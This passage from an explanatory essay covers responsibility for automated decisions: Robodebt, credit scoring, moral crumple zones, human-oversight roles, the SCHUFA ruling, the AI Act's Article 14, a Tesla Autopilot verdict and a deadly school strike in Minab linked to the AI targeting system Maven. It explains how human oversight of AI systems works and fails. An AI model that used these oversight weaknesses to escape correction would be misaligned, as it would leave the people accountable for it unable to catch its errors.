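Automation was only one cause. In 2015 the department had run a version of the scheme by hand, and that too relied on the employer's figure when people didn't reply. Its officials went ahead although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But a bad rule does limited damage when officers telephone people and write to employers. Removing the officers made it affordable to apply the rule to 866,857 mismatches, and also removed the people most likely to notice that the answers were wrong.

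### When the reaction does no harm

People often don't react, or react in a way that helps. German stations with no local rival could automate their pricing without changing their margins. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in job applications led to more hiring, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Perdomo and colleagues mention crime forecasts. Police may go where crime is predicted and deter it, which makes the forecast look wrong.

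The lender in the savings example would have welcomed the new accounts if saving had made people more likely to repay. If the 375 people who opened an account in the first round had become as likely to repay as the original savers, the gap would have stayed at 30 points, and the share of all applicants who repay would have risen from 75% to 86%. The lender would not have needed to retrain the score. Applicants respond to the same reward in both versions, but the outcome depends on whether the thing they change causes repayment or only indicates it.

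### Finding out beforehand

Before a lender starts using a credit score, it can learn a good deal by asking what an applicant could do to raise the score, how much effort or money that would take, and whether someone who did it would be a better borrower. An applicant can open an account in an afternoon, but a five-year record of paying bills on time is hard to produce without actually paying them on time.

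The lender can then measure the reaction on a small scale, for example by giving 10 points for an account in some towns and 20 in others. It should vary the points by town rather than by applicant, because the effects can reach people who never deal with the machine. Comparing workers who used the letter-writing button with workers who didn't would have missed much of the damage, since careful letters lost value for both groups. The German study also needed towns where every station had adopted the software. The trial has to last long enough for people to work out what raises their score.

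Good accuracy after launch does not show that a predictor is valuable, as the lender's successful check at the stable point suggests. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of introducing a system from the effect of retraining it. At a stable point, retraining has almost no effect, but introducing the system may have had a large one. Detecting that effect requires a comparison with places that don't have the system or with records from before it arrived.

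The Australian department had much of the evidence it needed. Its 2015 pilots showed that only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so the system's default would decide most cases. Officers could have used the old method to check a few hundred of the people who hadn't replied and counted how many owed the averaged amount. Instead, the department rolled out the online system without properly evaluating the pilots.

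The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. A lender might reasonably object to publishing its rules, because applicants could open savings accounts just to look more creditworthy. That objection applies where people can easily change an indicator without changing what it is meant to measure. It has little force for past income, which nobody can change. The most that people could have done with Robodebt's rules was point out the mistake.

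## Who is responsible when a machine performs one step of a decision?

A person can stay responsible for a decision after a machine has taken over most of it. A loan officer who signs every approval still answers for the loans, even if a computed score determines nearly all of them. The lender that organized the work and the company that built the score also influenced the result, and lawmakers and courts have divided the responsibility in quite different ways.

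### The nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs blame, but this protects the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. No instrument showed them directly how much cooling water was left. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, and had kept the plant running. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the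 accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the organisation, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that people nearly always use "human error" to mean the operator's error, and seldom the designer's or the manager's.

Aviation rules encourage this. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, it was working as certified, so under these rules only the crew could have failed. Airbus had already begun replacing the type of speed sensor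 that froze, but had not yet done so on that aircraft.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In six known accidents in the 1980s, it gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when an accident is sudden and public and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their coverage in the American press, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

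In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who according to police had probably been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, because the driver wasn't doing her job. But Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a car that usually needed no help, and people are known to be bad at that.

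### Nine jobs for one person

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human in the loop, without saying what that person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that lawmakers might intend for that person. The table applies them to a loan officer who works with a computed score.

| Role | What the officer does | What the officer needs |
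|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Overrules scores that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Authority to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops lending if the system fails | Skill, and a way to switch it off |
| Justificatory | Gives applicants reasons | Knowledge of how the score works |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person | Time with the applicant |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
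| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slows the process down | A step that the software can't skip |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | The job |
| Interface | Helps applicants use the system | Familiarity with the system |

One officer often can't fill all these roles. Suppose the system refuses 40 applicants a day and the officer has 300 minutes. If each refusal takes six minutes to explain, the explanations take 240 minutes. The remaining hour is enough to check six files properly for mistakes. A law that required only "human involvement" would let the lender choose between the explanations and the checks, and the lender might choose whichever was easier to document.

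People can also defend one human role by presenting it as another. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to argue that only they can catch the machine's errors. They may be right, but if the aim is fewer errors, a better machine might do more than keeping a person to check it.

Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits shows what a person can add by correcting a machine's errors. The system flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and accused those who didn't reply of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may not explain the whole difference, because their cases may have differed from the rest. Many of the reviewed accusations were still false, and a reviewer who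 signed them would have been an obvious person to blame.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a consumer will repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete data she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

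This mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If SCHUFA had made no decision, Article 22 did not apply to it.

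The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023). The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise, applicants would have no way to get the score explained. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

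Automating the risk estimate thus moved the legal decision from the bank to the company that supplied the estimate. A bank employee who must sign each loan is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, but the CJEU asked how far the outcome depended on the score.

Whether a credit score is itself a decision depends on how lenders use it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. To classify the score, the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another reads their files and lends to 40 of them. The same score could be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second. The court set no percentage, and a scoring company may not know how closely its customers follow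 its scores. The ruling also didn't settle whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

The ruling narrows a loophole. Wilson and colleagues worry that adding a person to an automated decision can remove the GDPR's protection, because the decision no longer rests "solely" on a machine. After this case, an outside company's score can still count as a decision when a bank clerk merely passes on its consequences.

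### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 specifies what the human must be able to do. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate, which a decision must pass through, and a person on the loop to a switch, which can stop the system. Many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires something closer to a working switch.

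Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop them, must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

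Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The provider designed the system, and the organisation using it only had to follow the manual. The final Act partly meets this criticism. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But the Act doesn't specify how many decisions one person may oversee or how long they should have for each. For example, a lender could train its officers well and give them full authority to overrule a score, but send them a new file every thirty seconds.

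The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. The rules for such uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers set these later dates in 2026, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Council approved the changes in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

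The legal scholar Ben Green raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined more than forty policies and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he argues that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can buy a poor system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person for the ones that get through.

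Research on monitoring gives Green's argument a good deal of support. Wilson and colleagues add a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decisions rather than creative work, and in cases where the AI alone had outperformed people. These results suggest that adding a person to a good system is a poor way to make it safer. An agency could still gain from the combination, since the results don't show that it was worse than people working unaided.

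Green's objection applies most clearly to rules that an organisation can satisfy by having somebody present. Article 14 is stricter, because the provider of a high-risk system hasn't complied if nobody can in fact oversee it, whatever the human's job title. Much therefore depends on who checks compliance. The provider of a credit score will normally assess its own, and it has little reason to look hard for evidence that loan officers can't do what the manual requires.

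### Dividing fault between driver and maker

American juries have had to divide fault in crashes where the car was steering and controlling its speed but the driver was supposed to supervise. Elish quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who introduced such a system in 2015 as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off" but told drivers in the same statement to keep them on the wheel. In 2023, two California juries found Tesla not liable for crashes in which its Autopilot system was allegedly at fault.

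A federal jury in Miami reached a different result on 1 August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

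The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury held the driver mainly responsible but didn't let his mistake excuse the manufacturer, which is the outcome Elish feared would be rare. Another jury could hear the same evidence and choose other percentages. The verdict also came six years after the crash, and only because the plaintiffs didn't settle with Tesla first. Carmakers can learn from it that they can't safely expect customers to do all the supervising, but not how much they can expect.

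### The strike on a school in Minab

The same question arises in military targeting. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which Newsweek published in November 2026, press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

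Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

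Amodei's statement describes who was in the loop, but not what that person could have known. If the press reports are right about the outdated intelligence, an officer who checked a proposed target against the same records would have found nothing wrong. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each review took, because many people may have been reviewing targets at once, and they may have prepared some of them long before. To assign responsibility, an investigation would have to establish who approved this target, what information and how much time they had, who was supposed to keep the records current, and what happened to the warnings.

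### Who should answer?

One proposal is to make the companies that build automated systems pay for more of the harm. They know most about how a system can fail, and can correct a fault for every user at once. But they don't control how others use it. If a scoring company has to pay even after warning lenders not to use its score for the self-employed, lenders have less reason to heed the warning. One such proposal, the EU's since-withdrawn AI Liability Directive, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues note that this gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved.

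It seems fairer to match people's duties to the control they actually have. Crootof and colleagues accept that someone can legitimately answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. But formal control can differ from control in practice. Many American states require doctors to consult a computed risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score insists that it doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. A court that looked only at the doctor's formal authority would conclude that the doctor was free to choose.

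Matching duties to control could also leave nobody responsible, because designers, buyers, managers and operators may each have too little control to be held to account. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its interface, training and working conditions, as American regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. This is expensive, and it works better where failure is easy to recognise, as in a train crash, than where people disagree about it, such as whether a lender treated an applicant fairly.

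Others would remove people who oversee a system only in name. Green proposes that before they adopt a system, government agencies should have to show that people can oversee it. Agencies that can't show this should not rely on human oversight to justify the system. The objection is that people with little formal power sometimes prevent a disaster. In 1983, against his orders, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An evaluation beforehand might well have concluded that an officer in his position would pass the warning on. But such a person can stay as a last safeguard without being liable for the machine's mistakes, while the organisation that chose the system answers for how it performs.

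These proposals can work together, as the Miami jury showed when it held both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. At a lender, the scoring company could answer for the score's accuracy on the kinds of applicant it was sold for. The lender could answer for the cut-off, the staffing and the choice of score. Officers could answer for the cases they actually judged, which the lender's records would help to identify. If officers regularly overrule the score without penalty, they probably have the control that their signature implies. If they have thirty seconds for each file and must justify every disagreement to a manager, the lender is making the decisions, even though officers sign them.
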